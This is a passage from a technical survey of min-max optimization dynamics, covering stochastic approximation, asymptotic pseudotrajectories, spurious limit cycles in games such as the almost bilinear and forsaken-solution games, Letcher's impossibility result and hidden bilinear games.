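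The alternating method oscillates because the run was too short, so the oscillation does not contradict Kim and Kim's theorem. The pair (x₁, y₁) behaves near zero like the example family with a = −1 and b = 1. At the experiment's step size of 1/36, the origin attracts only once τ exceeds about 1,200. The growing schedule had raised τ to only about 309 by the end of the run, and would need about six million iterations to reach 1,200. The convergence of (x₂, y₂) to zero is a more fundamental failure, because that point satisfies the refined condition and a larger τ does not make it unstable.

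Two further experiments removed parts of CA-GDA:

- **No comparisons.** On f₁ and f₂ the iterates approached the wrong stationary point at the origin, as the extragradient methods had on f₁.
- **No margin.** On f = xy with ℓ = 1/2, the method kept making large jumps around the solution. A jump changes the payoff by x⁺ℓU, which is positive half the time however small x⁺ is. Over 2,000 iterations the method accepted a median of 1,005.5 jumps. With the adaptive margin it accepted none and converged.

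All the experiments used fixed parameters and no restarts, so they test the gradient update and the comparison but not the restart procedure that the global theorem depends on.

### Degenerate points, noise and running time

The global theorem excludes any function with a degenerate stationary point, such as a function whose solutions form a curve. The gradient is zero everywhere on such a curve, so the Hessian is singular in the direction of the curve. Overparameterized models, the main motivation for studying singular f_yy, often have continuous families of solutions like this, and the local theorem does not cover them either.

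Calmness is a further restriction, even where the full Hessian is nonsingular. Take

f = −x₁² + x₂y + x₁y³,

whose only stationary point is the origin. The origin is a local minimax point, with a response radius proportional to δ^(1/3), but it is not calm. The restricted Schur complement there is −2, so CA-GDA's gradient update has a multiplier greater than 1 and almost never converges to the function's only local solution.

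Both theorems also assume exact gradients and function values. The margin tends to zero near a solution, so even a small error in the function values could exceed it and trigger a jump. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open how to choose margins and sample sizes when the data are noisy, as they are in most machine learning.

There is also no bound on the number of steps before the final trial. The proof that the method stops restarting relies on a random centre eventually landing close enough to a solution. Suppose "close enough" means within 0.01 of a target at distance 1 from the starting point. With one variable per player, a random centre has three coordinates, and the probability that it lands there is about one in six million. With ten variables per player, it has 30 coordinates, and the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷. A trial may well converge from much farther away, but the theorem does not establish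 how often this happens. Kim and Kim note that even in minimization, finding a local minimum is NP-hard in the worst case, so a useful bound may need stronger assumptions about f.

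## Why an algorithm's limit need not contain a stationary point

The eigenvalues of J show which stationary points attract nearby iterates, but they don't describe runs that never come close to a stationary point. For example, GDA on f = xy with step size 1/n circles the origin forever. Hsieh and colleagues study where such runs end up by comparing many methods with a single differential equation, the mean dynamics dz/dt = V(z).

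### The Robbins–Monro template

The comparison uses a template that goes back to Robbins and Monro's 1951 work on stochastic approximation. Each step follows V up to an error:

z_{n+1} = z_n + η_n [V(z_n) + ξ_n + b_n].

The noise ξ_n has mean zero given the history of the run, and the bias b_n is the systematic part of the error. The step sizes η_n shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the iterates can still travel any distance.

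GDA with noisy gradients fits the template with b_n = 0. Extragradient fits it too, although it updates with a gradient from a different point. Without noise, its trial point is ẑ_n = z_n + η_n V(z_n), and its bias is b_n = V(ẑ_n) − V(z_n). If V has Lipschitz constant L and f has Lipschitz constant M, then

‖b_n‖ ≤ L‖ẑ_n − z_n‖ = η_n L‖V(z_n)‖ ≤ η_n LM.

The trial step therefore adds only a bias of order η_n. On f = xy, this bias is exactly −η_n z_n, which pulls the iterates toward the origin and makes extragradient converge with constant steps.

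| Method | Source of the bias | Order of the bias | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | none | 0 | bounded |
| Proximal point | gradient from the end of the step | η_n | no noise |
| Extragradient | gradient from the trial point | η_n | bounded |
| Optimistic method | trial point based on an old gradient | η_n | bounded |
| Alternating updates | max-player responds to the new x | η_n, added to the method's own | unchanged |
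| Function values only | sampling at distance δ_n | δ_n | of order 1/δ_n² |

The method in the last row uses no gradients. It estimates the slope by moving one randomly chosen coordinate by ±δ_n, evaluating f there, multiplying the value by the number of coordinates, and dividing by δ_n. A small δ_n reduces the bias but magnifies the noise.

Hsieh and colleagues also include schemes with several steps per player, such as the common GAN recipe of five discriminator updates for every generator update. Up to a small bias, this recipe follows the adjusted field (−∇x f, 5∇y f), which corresponds to a timescale ratio of τ = 5. The theory covers every fixed τ in this way, but each τ has its own mean dynamics and attractors. A ratio that grows during the run, as in Kim and Kim's method, does not fit the template.

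### Conditions on the steps and errors

With E for expectation, the main results assume that b_n → 0 with probability 1 and that

Σ η_n E‖b_n‖ < ∞ and Σ η_n² E(1 + ‖b_n‖² + ‖ξ_n‖²) < ∞.

For a first-order method whose gradient noise has bounded variance, step sizes of n^(−p) with 1/2 < p ≤ 1 work. Constant steps and steps of 1/√n are too large because their squares have an infinite sum. If the method uses only function values, η_n = 1/n and δ_n = n^(−1/3) work.

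Both f and V must be Lipschitz. A coercivity condition,

⟨V(z), z⟩ ≤ 0 for all sufficiently large z,

prevents a persistent outward drift. Together with the conditions on the errors, it keeps the iterates bounded with probability 1. Every convex-concave f with a stationary point satisfies it, after a shift of the origin to that point.

### Iterates track the mean dynamics

Let t_n = η_1 + … + η_{n−1} be the time elapsed before step n, and let Z(t) be the path that joins the iterates by straight lines and passes through z_n at time t_n. Write Θ_h(z) for the point that the mean dynamics reach from z after time h. The path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory if, for every T > 0,

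max over 0 ≤ h ≤ T of ‖Z(t + h) − Θ_h(Z(t))‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

If the flow restarts from the algorithm's current position, the two stay close for a time T, and the gap between them tends to zero as the restart point moves later in the run. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996) introduced a general theory of such paths in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories and Chain Recurrent Flows, with Applications*.

An asymptotic pseudotrajectory need not follow any single trajectory forever. For f = xy, Θ_h rotates the plane by h radians. Suppose a path rotates at unit speed while its radius keeps moving back and forth between 1 and 3, at a rate that tends to zero. This path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, but it never converges to a single circle.

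Hsieh and colleagues prove that, under the conditions above, the iterates form an asymptotic pseudotrajectory with probability 1. Over a window of length T, the biases add up to at most T times the largest of them, and this bound tends to zero. The noise terms partly cancel, and because Σ η_n² E‖ξ_n‖² is finite, their largest accumulated effect within a window also tends to zero. Since V is Lipschitz, these small errors can move the path only slightly away from the flow within the window.

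With step sizes η_n = 1/n, the elapsed time (the sum of the step sizes) grows only like log n. On f = xy, each further turn of GDA around the origin therefore takes about 535 times as many steps as the run has taken so far. At step 10,000, GDA moves by a ten-thousandth of its distance from the origin, while the gradient norm equals that distance. A stopping rule based on the length of the last step would report convergence at a point that is far from stationary.

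### Limits lie in chain-transitive sets

A set S is invariant if Θ_t(S) = S for every t, so trajectories in S stay there both forwards and backwards in time. A nonempty, compact invariant set is internally chain-transitive if the flow, with arbitrarily small jumps, can connect any two of its points. In symbols, for all p and q in S and all ε, T > 0, there are points p = p₀, p₁, …, p_k = q in S and times h_i ≥ T with

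‖Θ_{h_i}(p_{i−1}) − p_i‖ < ε for i = 1, …, k.

Equivalently, S has no proper attractor, which is a smaller set that draws in all nearby points of S. Hsieh and colleagues use this as their definition and rely on Benaïm's *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999) for the equivalence.

For f = xy, every circle around the origin is internally chain-transitive, because a single trajectory covers it. Every closed disc around the origin is too, since small jumps can gradually move a chain inward or outward. For gradient descent on g(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the interval [0, 1] is invariant but not chain-transitive, because its points flow from 0 towards 1 and small jumps cannot bring a chain back.

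With probability 1, the limit set of the iterates is internally chain-transitive. Otherwise, it would have a proper attractor A, and the iterates would come close to A infinitely often. Once the errors became small enough, the iterates could no longer leave A's neighbourhood, so they could not keep returning to the limit points outside A, which contradicts the definition of a limit point.

Knowing where the trajectories of the mean dynamics end is not enough to predict the limit. Benaïm and Hirsch show this with an example of Ball's in polar coordinates:

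dr/dt = −r(r − 1)², dθ/dt = cos²θ + h(t), with h(t) → 0.

Without h, every trajectory converges to one of three stationary points, two of them on the unit circle. But if h is positive and its integral is infinite, a path that starts on the circle passes both points again and again, and its limit set is the whole circle. The vanishing error produces the small jumps that the definition allows. Benaïm and Hirsch also prove a partial converse, which implies that every internally chain-transitive set of a flow on Euclidean space is the limit set of some asymptotic pseudotrajectory.

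### Unstable invariant sets

Noisy first-order methods avoid unstable sets. An invariant set K is unstable in the required sense if the flow stretches displacements in some directions at a uniform exponential rate. Any stationary point where J has an eigenvalue with positive real part qualifies, and so do many periodic orbits. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the probability of the iterates converging to K is zero if V has continuous second derivatives and the noise satisfies two conditions:

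- its size never exceeds some fixed bound
- in every direction u, the expected positive part of ⟨ξ_n, u⟩ stays above a fixed positive constant.

Near K, there is a surface of points that the flow does not carry away. Bias and curvature can hold the iterates back only within a distance of order η_n from this surface. The remaining noise typically adds up to order (Σ_{k≥n} η_k²)^(1/2), which is much larger. For η_n = 1/n, the total noise is of order 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the distance. The noise therefore pushes the iterates out of that range, and the flow then carries them away.

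The avoidance theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas holds for all starting points except a set of measure zero. With noise, this exception is unnecessary, and even a run that starts exactly at an unstable point leaves it. The conditions exclude Gaussian noise because it is unbounded.

Avoiding unstable sets is not always desirable, because a solution can be unstable. For example, the strict local minimax point of −3x² + 4xy − y² is unstable at τ = 1. In any game that looks like this near a solution, the noise drives all these methods away from it. Avoiding an unstable point also doesn't guarantee that the iterates move far from it, because an attractor may surround the point.

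### Attractors capture nearby starts

An attractor is a compact invariant set S that draws in all trajectories from some neighbourhood at a uniform rate. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, for every α > 0, iterates that start in a certain neighbourhood of S converge to S with probability at least 1 − α if the steps are small enough. The neighbourhood does not depend on α, but the required step sizes do. Convergence here means that the distance to S tends to zero, so if S is a cycle, the iterates can keep moving around it.

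The proof uses an energy function, which exists near any attractor by a theorem of Conley. It is zero on S, positive elsewhere in a compact neighbourhood K, and strictly decreasing along the flow in K outside S. Each step of the algorithm lowers the energy by an amount of order η_n, apart from errors caused by noise, bias and curvature. If the accumulated errors never exceed some ε > 0, the iterates cannot leave K. The probability that the errors exceed ε is at most Γ/ε, where Γ is a weighted sum of the terms η_n E‖b_n‖ and η_n² E(1 + ‖b_n‖² + ‖ξ_n‖²). Small enough steps make Γ/ε less than α. If a run stays in K, its limit set is chain-transitive, and every chain-transitive set in K lies inside S.

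For first-order methods the bias is of order η_n, so Γ scales with the square of the step sizes. Halving every step size cuts the bound on the escape probability to about a quarter. Without noise, small enough steps guarantee capture.

If every eigenvalue of J at a stationary point has negative real part, the theorem implies that every method in the template converges to that point from nearby with high probability, even with noise. But the theorem applies equally to attractors that contain no stationary point. These spurious attractors exist even for polynomials with one variable per player, as the next section shows, and switching from GDA to extragradient does not remove them.

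### Why methods that differ on f = xy agree near an attractor

The bilinear game has no attractor, because nearby trajectories do not converge to any of its circular orbits. To first order in the step size, every method rotates the iterate. The methods differ only in their second-order terms, which move GDA's iterates outward and extragradient's inward.

Near an attractor, the flow pulls the iterates inward by an amount of order η_n, which eventually outweighs differences of order η_n². GDA, like extragradient, therefore converges on f(x, y) = 0.005x² + xy − 0.005y² when η is below about 0.02. If the x² and y² terms change sign, the flow moves away from the origin, and extragradient can reach it only with steps above about 0.02.

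Even on f = xy, the steps must be larger than the theorems allow for extragradient to converge while GDA diverges. With η_n = 1/n, the squared steps have a finite sum, so extragradient's distance to the origin approaches about 0.74 times its starting value. Its iterates keep circling near that radius, and GDA's circle farther out. With η_n = 1/√n, extragradient converges at a rate of 1/√n and GDA diverges. Hsieh and colleagues describe extragradient as converging to the solution on f = xy, which is true for constant steps but not for the vanishing steps in their theorems.

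They argue that exactly bilinear behaviour is exceptional, citing the Kupka–Smale theorem. The theorem implies that flows with degenerate periodic orbits, such as the circles of f = xy, are rare in the topological sense of Baire category. A small change to the flow usually destroys such orbits, but attractors survive small changes.

However, the theorem concerns all smooth vector fields, and most of these do not come from min-max problems. With one variable per player, V = (P, Q) comes from a function f only if ∂P/∂y = −∂Q/∂x. A typical perturbation violates this equation, so the theorem alone does not prove that degenerate orbits are rare among min-max problems. The quadratic terms of size 0.005 above are more direct evidence, since they break all the circles and the result is still a min-max problem. Some problems, such as matrix games in which players choose probabilities, are bilinear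 by construction, so results about typical problems need not apply to them.

### When chain-transitive sets contain only stationary points

In minimization, the same theory shows that gradient methods approach stationary points. Let V = −∇g, where g has at least as many continuous derivatives as variables and a compact set of stationary points. Suppose a chain-transitive set S contained points with different values of g. By Sard's theorem, some value c between them is not the value of g at any stationary point. The flow crosses the level g = c only downward, so the part of S where g < c would contain a proper attractor, which a chain-transitive set cannot have. Hence g is constant on S. Since g strictly decreases along every nonconstant trajectory, all points of S are stationary.

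The argument requires a function that decreases along the flow. If f is strictly convex-concave and has a solution z*, then ‖z − z*‖² is such a function, but for general f there may be none.

With one variable per player, a condition on curvature is enough. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that if a flow in the plane shrinks areas and has at most countably many stationary points, every bounded asymptotic pseudotrajectory converges to a single stationary point. A cycle is impossible because the flow would map the region inside it onto itself, without loss of area. The flow of V shrinks areas if its divergence is negative, which means

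f_yy < f_xx everywhere.

This inequality is half of the linear stability test for τ = 1 at a stationary point, and it rules out cycles if it holds everywhere. For example, f(x, y) = sin(x + y) + 0.05(x² − y²) is neither convex in x nor concave in y, but f_xx exceeds f_yy by 0.2 at every point. Its only stationary point is (−10, 10), a strict local Nash point, and every bounded run that tracks the mean dynamics converges to it. In other games that satisfy the inequality, the limit may not be a solution. The only stationary point of 3x² + 4xy + y², for instance, is the origin, where the function is at a minimum in y rather than a maximum.

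Without the curvature condition, limit sets in the plane are still fairly simple. Benaïm and Hirsch show that if the stationary points are isolated, the limit set consists of stationary points, periodic orbits and closed chains of trajectories that connect stationary points. For a generic planar vector field, the limit set is a single stationary point or periodic orbit.

### How far the theorems reach

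The results describe limits and give no rates, so a run of realistic length may end long before the predicted behaviour appears. Suppose, for example, that the flow's distance from a stationary point grows like e^(0.01t). Doubling that distance takes 69 units of time, which is about 10³⁰ steps with η_n = 1/n but only about 4,300 with η_n = n^(−0.6).

Many practitioners use constant steps, which the theorems exclude. In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, GDA and extragradient with a constant step of 0.01 stayed close to the same attractors as with vanishing steps. Larger constant steps can change the outcome, and a later section covers conditions under which extragradient with a constant step escapes a cycle. The theorems also don't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate using past gradients.

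Requiring f to be Lipschitz on the whole plane excludes every nonconstant quadratic, including xy, though this matters little for runs that stay in a bounded region. The coercivity condition is sufficient but not necessary for boundedness. For example, the trajectories for −x² + 5xy − y² at τ = 1 are closed ellipses, even though ⟨V(z), z⟩ = 2x² − 2y² is positive whenever |x| > |y|. Capture by an attractor does not depend on coercivity, because the energy argument shows that the iterates stay confined.

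*A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) extends the approach to constrained games with any number of players. Its methods add up gradient steps in an auxiliary variable and map the total back to the permitted set. As before, the limit sets are chain-transitive, here under a weaker form of coercivity, and runs that start near an attractor with a suitable energy function converge to it with high probability.

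Constraints can also create a topological obstacle that does not depend on vanishing steps. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) construct a quadratic game with three variables per player, each in [0, 1], whose stationary points form a closed loop of six edges and one isolated point. They prove that no continuous deterministic update rule can leave every stationary point fixed and make the stationary set a stable global attractor. Applying such a rule enough times would map the entire box into a thin neighbourhood of the stationary set while keeping the loop fixed. The loop can shrink to a point within the box, so it could also shrink to a point within that neighbourhood, which is impossible.

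This is a weaker obstacle than a spurious attractor. A similar argument applies whenever the stationary set has separate pieces, because the image of a box under a continuous map is connected. For example, the argument rules out a stable global attractor for gradient descent on x⁴/4 − x²/2 over [−2, 2], whose stationary points are −1, 0 and 1. Yet gradient descent with small steps converges to one of these points from every start. Stability fails because iterates that start near 0 move away before they converge.

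## Games in which gradient methods settle on cycles

Some games with spurious attractors are simple enough that one can locate the cycle by hand and check what kind of solution, if any, the algorithms fail to reach.

### The almost bilinear game

Hsieh and colleagues add a small term in y to the bilinear game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε > 0.

The mean dynamics are

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³),

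and the origin is the only stationary point. In the rate of change of r² = x² + y², the terms from xy cancel:

d(r²)/dt = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

A trajectory therefore moves outward while |y| < 1 and inward while |y| > 1. For small ε its radius barely changes during one turn, so y² and y⁴ can stand for their averages over a circle, which are r²/2 and 3r⁴/8. The average rate is

2ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8).

This is 0.25ε at r² = 1, zero at r² = 4/3 and −ε at r² = 2. Trajectories from inside and outside approach a cycle near the circle of radius 1.155, and the difference between r² and 4/3 shrinks like e^(−εt). The gradient norm on the cycle is also about 1.155, so no point on it is close to stationary.

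Hsieh and colleagues prove that the cycle exists for small ε. Differentiating the second equation gives a stronger result:

d²y/dt² − ε(1 − 3y²) dy/dt + y = 0.

Up to a rescaling of y, this is the van der Pol equation, a standard model of a self-sustaining electrical oscillation. By classical results, it has exactly one cycle for every ε > 0, and every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to that cycle. The capture theorem of the previous section implies that GDA, extragradient and the other methods in the template also converge to it if they start nearby and their steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate.

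The game has no local minimax point for the algorithms to find. Every local minimax point on the whole plane is stationary, and the only stationary point is the origin. There f_yy = ε is positive, so y = 0 is a local minimum of f(0, y) rather than the local maximum that the definition requires. The game does have global minimax points. If x = 0, the max-player's best choices are y = 1 and y = −1, and both give f = ε/4. If x moves away from 0, the max-player can pick whichever of the two has the same sign as x and get at least |x| + ε/4. So (0, 1) and (0, −1) are global minimax points, but neither is stationary, because ∇x f = y is 1 or −1 there. As with 0.2xy − cos y, the global minimax points occur where two distant maxima in y have equal value.

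The origin is a local maximin point, so it locally solves the game in which the max-player moves first. A method that reached it would find a stationary point, but not a solution to the game in which the min-player moves first.

A larger timescale ratio does not remove the cycle. With ratio τ the first equation becomes dx/dt = −y/τ, and y still follows a van der Pol equation, with a different frequency. When τ is much larger than 1/ε², the motion has a simple description in terms of the game:

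- While y sits on the peak near 1, the min-player lowers x. The peak shifts towards smaller y and disappears when x reaches about −0.385ε.
- The max-player then climbs to the other peak, at y ≈ −1.155. The min-player now gains by raising x, until that peak disappears at x ≈ 0.385ε.

In this regime, the min-player's variable x stays within 0.385ε of its globally optimal value, zero, even though neither player converges.

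### The forsaken-solution game

The second example of Hsieh and colleagues has two cycles, one inside the other:

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

Along the mean dynamics,

½ d(r²)/dt = 0.45x − r²/2 + 2r⁴ − r⁶ + x²y²(3r² − 4).

On the circle r² = 1.2 the right-hand side is at least 0.017, so every trajectory there moves outward. On r² = 4 it is at most −1.1, so every trajectory moves inward. Nothing can leave the ring between the two circles, and the ring contains no stationary point. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in the plane that stays away from stationary points approaches a cycle, so the ring contains one. (The published proof uses the circles r² = 4/3 and r² = 2, where the inequalities fail at some points. The conclusion holds with the circles used here.)

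The game's only stationary point lies inside the inner circle, at about (0.078, 0.412), and attracts nearby trajectories. Trajectories that start on the inner circle move outward, so a second cycle must lie between the stationary point and the circle. This cycle repels trajectories on at least one side. A trajectory that starts outside it cannot cross it, and so cannot reach the stationary point.

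Hsieh and colleagues call the shielded point desirable and describe it as a min-max solution that the algorithms forsake. The second derivatives do not support this description. With ψ″(z) = ½ − 6z² + 5z⁴, they are

f_xx = ψ″(0.078) ≈ 0.46, f_yy = −ψ″(0.412) ≈ +0.37, f_xy = 1.

Since f_yy is positive, the max-player is at a local minimum of its own payoff. The point is therefore neither a local Nash point (Hsieh and colleagues' definition of a local solution) nor a local minimax point. It is a strict local maximin point, because f_xx is positive and the Schur complement for the reverse order of play, f_yy − f_xy²/f_xx, is about −1.78. The payoff there is about −0.03, and the max-player could raise it to 0.27 by moving to y ≈ 1.3 with x unchanged.

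At τ = 1 the eigenvalues are −0.045 ± 0.91i, so the point is only weakly stable. It stops attracting GDA once τ exceeds f_xx/f_yy ≈ 1.24, as any point that is not local minimax must at some finite τ. The global minimax points, (0, 1.31) and (0, −1.31), are again two tied peaks and again not stationary. The game therefore has no local minimax point that a cycle could keep GDA from reaching. It shows that stability at τ = 1 and a plausible central position in the plot are not enough to identify a solution.

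### A global Nash point behind a repelling cycle

Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, provide a game with the same structure and a genuine solution in the middle. They take

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), now with ψ(z) = 2z⁶/21 − z⁴/3 + z²/3,

and restrict x and y to [−4/3, 4/3]. Since ψ is positive everywhere except at zero, the origin is a global Nash equilibrium. It is also a strict local Nash point, with f_xx = 2/3 and f_yy = −2/3, so it attracts GDA at every timescale ratio.

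It does not attract every start. The average of ½ d(r²)/dt over a circle is

−(2/3)r² + r⁴ − (5/14)r⁶,

which is zero at r² ≈ 1.09 and r² ≈ 1.71. The first value gives a repelling cycle of radius about 1.05, and the second an attracting cycle of radius about 1.31. Small-step runs that start inside the repelling cycle reach the solution. This region covers roughly half of the permitted square, and runs from the other half end on the outer cycle. Here the failure is real: the solution is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, and no other point is stationary in the interior, yet it captures only half of the starts.

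The players' own terms, ψ(x) and −ψ(y), cause this behavior. Near the origin, both terms pull the players inward. When a player's variable is between about 0.85 and 1.27 in absolute value, ψ falls with distance from zero, so that player's term pushes it outward. Beyond 1.27, the term pulls inward again. The interaction xy carries the players around the origin through all these regions, so the outcome depends on the balance of inward and outward pushes over a full turn.

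Pethick and colleagues also design games directly in polar coordinates. In one of them the radius obeys

dr/dt = −ar(r² − 1)(r² − 9/16), with a > 0,

while the angle changes at a constant rate. This gives an attracting cycle at radius 1 and a repelling one at radius 3/4, and extra factors add more cycles at any chosen radii. In this construction each player has its own loss, and the two losses do not sum to zero. It is therefore a two-player game but not a min-max problem.

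### Tests of practical remedies

Hsieh and colleagues used their two games to test several remedies that their theorems do not cover. These methods either left the iterates on a cycle or led them to a point that is not a minimax solution.

**Averaging.** In convex-concave problems, the average of the iterates can converge to a solution even if the iterates circle around it. The gradient field V averages to zero over one turn of a cycle because the trajectory returns to its starting point. If V is linear, it is also zero at the average point, but a nonlinear V need not be. In the forsaken-solution game, the averaged run stopped at a point that is not stationary. The almost bilinear game is symmetric under a half-turn about the origin, so the time average over its cycle is the origin, where the max-player is at a local minimum.

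**Constant steps.** The constant-step runs mentioned in the previous section used η = 0.01 and, for the almost bilinear game, ε = 0.1. They stayed near the cycle, but the step size does shift it slightly. A GDA step of size η adds about η²r² to the squared radius and an extragradient step removes about as much, which moves the balance from r² = 4/3 to

r² ≈ (4/3)(1 + η/ε) for GDA and r² ≈ (4/3)(1 − η/ε) for extragradient.

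With the experiment's values, these are 1.47 and 1.2. Once η exceeds about ε, the extragradient cycle disappears and the iterates spiral into the origin.

**Second-order methods.** Consensus optimization adds to V a multiple λ of the direction that reduces ½‖V‖². In the almost bilinear game this term is roughly −λz, a pull towards the origin. Near the origin, the outward growth has rate ε/2, so the pull outweighs it once λ exceeds about ε/2. This agrees with the experiments, in which consensus optimization was the only method tested that left the cycle, converging to the origin. In the forsaken-solution game, with λ = 0.2, it was caught by a cycle much like the one that traps GDA. Symplectic gradient adjustment, which corrects for the rotating part of the field, and competitive gradient descent, in which each player anticipates the other's step, did no better in that game.

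Hsieh and colleagues ran Adam and an extragradient version of it with PyTorch's default settings. Both converged to the origin of the almost bilinear game, and neither reached the shielded point of the forsaken-solution game. Hsieh and colleagues call the origin a very bad solution because it is a max-min point. By the calculation above, the shielded point is also a max-min point, so a min-player who moves first loses nothing by missing it.

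Pethick and colleagues tested extragradient with noisy gradients on their game with the global Nash point. When both the trial and update step sizes shrank over time, the iterates settled on the attracting cycle. When only the update step size shrank, they escaped to the solution. Without noise and with fixed step sizes, all the extragradient variants they tried converged on this game. On the forsaken-solution game, three variants ended on the outer cycle. Only a variant that lengthens its trial step according to the local curvature reached the stationary point, though that point is maximin.

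These tests cover a handful of games in the plane, mostly with a few starting points each, so they show that a remedy can fail but not how often.

### Games with no acceptable stationary point

A new update rule might still seem able to avoid all such failures. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that two modest requirements already rule out convergence in some games. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if

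- it stops only at stationary points, and
- for suitable settings, such as a small step size, it converges to a strict maximum only from a set of starting points of measure zero.

In a min-max problem, a strict maximum is a stationary point where f_xx is negative definite and f_yy is positive definite. At such a point, either player would gain from any small move while the other stays put, so avoiding these points is a weak requirement for an algorithm.

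Letcher's min-max example is

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Its only stationary point is the origin, where f_xx = −1 and f_yy = 1. Along the mean dynamics,

½ d(r²)/dt = r² − x⁴ − y⁴.

Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the radius grows when r² < 1 and shrinks when r² > 2. Every trajectory that starts away from the origin therefore ends up in the ring 1 ≤ r² ≤ 2 and approaches a cycle there. The cause is the same as in the almost bilinear game, except that here both players' curvature pushes outward near the origin and inward far from it. The ring contains a spurious attractor, and a similar argument with τx² + y² in place of r² shows that there is one at every timescale ratio.

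Letcher proves that, in this game, several existing methods almost surely produce bounded iterates that never converge if the steps are small enough. These include GDA, alternating GDA, extragradient, the optimistic method, consensus optimization and several methods in which players anticipate each other's learning. Unlike the theorems of Hsieh and colleagues, the result covers constant steps and needs no noise. It is less specific about the outcome, because Letcher uses "cycle" for any bounded sequence that fails to converge, whether or not there is a closed orbit. The ring calculation shows that the flow does have a closed orbit.

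The restriction to small steps is needed because with large steps the iterates can diverge or converge to the origin. Extragradient can even stop at a nonstationary point if its trial step lands exactly on the origin, where the gradient is zero, because the update then leaves the iterate unchanged.

The theorem about all reasonable algorithms uses a slightly different game, in which each player minimizes its own loss:

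L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + c(x, y),
L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. The interaction terms cancel when the losses are added, but the private terms do not. Both losses tend to infinity in every direction, which cannot happen in a min-max problem because one player's loss is the negative of the other's. The only stationary point is again a strict maximum at the origin. An algorithm that does not send both losses to infinity must therefore converge to that maximum, converge to a point that is not stationary, or keep moving forever. A reasonable algorithm is left with the last option. In 1,000 simulated runs with steps of 0.01, each of the existing methods kept cycling every time.

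No such game exists with a single player. A continuous function that tends to infinity in every direction has a global minimum, so there is a point gradient descent can converge to.

Algorithms can still fail to converge when a game has a good stationary point. Letcher alters the second game within a distance σ < 0.1 of the origin and leaves the dynamics outside unchanged. In the altered game, the origin is the only stationary point and is a strict minimum for both players. For any reasonable algorithm and any fixed bounded and continuous distribution of starting points, σ can be chosen small enough that the algorithm fails to converge with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

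By Letcher's corollary, the result also rules out a universal measure of progress. For a reasonable algorithm whose iterates stay bounded in these games, there is no continuous function, bounded below, that decreases at every step except at the algorithm's fixed points. An earlier section already excluded the most obvious candidate by showing that V is generally not a gradient.

The significance of the impossibility result depends on its first requirement. Letcher justifies this requirement on the grounds that a player with a nonzero gradient could do better by moving, which is true if the other player stays put. But in the min-max example, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) solve the sequential game, with value 1/4, and they are not stationary. If the min-player lowers x from 0 while y = 1, the max-player can switch to y = −1 and raise the payoff above 1/4. An algorithm that returned (0, 1) would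 therefore solve the sequential game correctly but be unreasonable by Letcher's definition. Finding such a point, however, requires comparing distant values of y, which a method that follows local gradients does not do.

Local methods cannot find a local minimax point in these games because none exists, so a better update rule would not help. Hu and Simchi-Levi's global convergence theorem is consistent with this, because it assumes that the game has at least one calm local minimax point.

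### Hidden bilinear games

The cycles discussed so far attract nearby runs. A second kind does not, and it arises in games structured more like a GAN. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study hidden bilinear games. Each player can adjust only the parameters of a smooth function, such as a network, and the outputs of the two functions are the strategies in a bilinear game.

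If the hidden game has two strategies per player, let P(x) be the probability with which the min-player uses its first strategy and Q(y) the same for the max-player. When the hidden game has a unique equilibrium (p, q) in which both players randomize, the payoff is, up to a constant,

f(x, y) = v(P(x) − p)(Q(y) − q), with v ≠ 0,

and the mean dynamics are

dx/dt = −v(Q(y) − q)∇P(x), dy/dt = v(P(x) − p)∇Q(y).

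However many parameters x contains, it always moves along ∇P(x), forwards or backwards, so it stays on a single gradient ascent curve of P. P strictly increases along that curve, so the value of P determines x. Likewise, the value of Q determines y. The values of P and Q therefore describe the whole motion, and Flokas and colleagues show that a certain function of these two numbers stays constant.

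Matching pennies gives a case that can be checked by hand. Each player shows heads or tails, the max-player wins one unit if the coins match, and the min-player wins one unit if they differ. If each player sets its probability of heads through a logistic function, P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and likewise for Q, the payoff is

f(x, y) = tanh(x/2) tanh(y/2).

The conserved quantity is cosh x + cosh y. Its first term changes at the rate sinh(x) dx/dt = −tanh(x/2) tanh(y/2), and its second term changes at the opposite rate. Trajectories therefore cycle around the closed curves on which the sum is constant. These curves do not attract nearby trajectories, since a small push moves a trajectory onto a neighbouring curve, where it stays. The game xy, which this game resembles near the origin, behaves the same way, but this game is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

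When the closed curves do not attract nearby trajectories, the outcome depends on the method, as it does on xy. A GDA step follows the tangent to a level curve of cosh x + cosh y. Because this function is strictly convex, the step always ends on a larger level curve, so GDA drifts away from the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues prove that the conserved quantity never decreases under GDA for a family of hidden games with logistic outputs. Close to the origin, extragradient with a small constant step moves inward, as on xy.

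The outward drift can look like convergence. At (10, 10) both players choose heads almost with certainty, and the gradient norm is only about 0.00013 because the logistic function is nearly flat there. A stopping rule with tolerance 0.001 would accept this point as approximately stationary, even though its payoff is 0.9998 and the equilibrium value of the game is 0.

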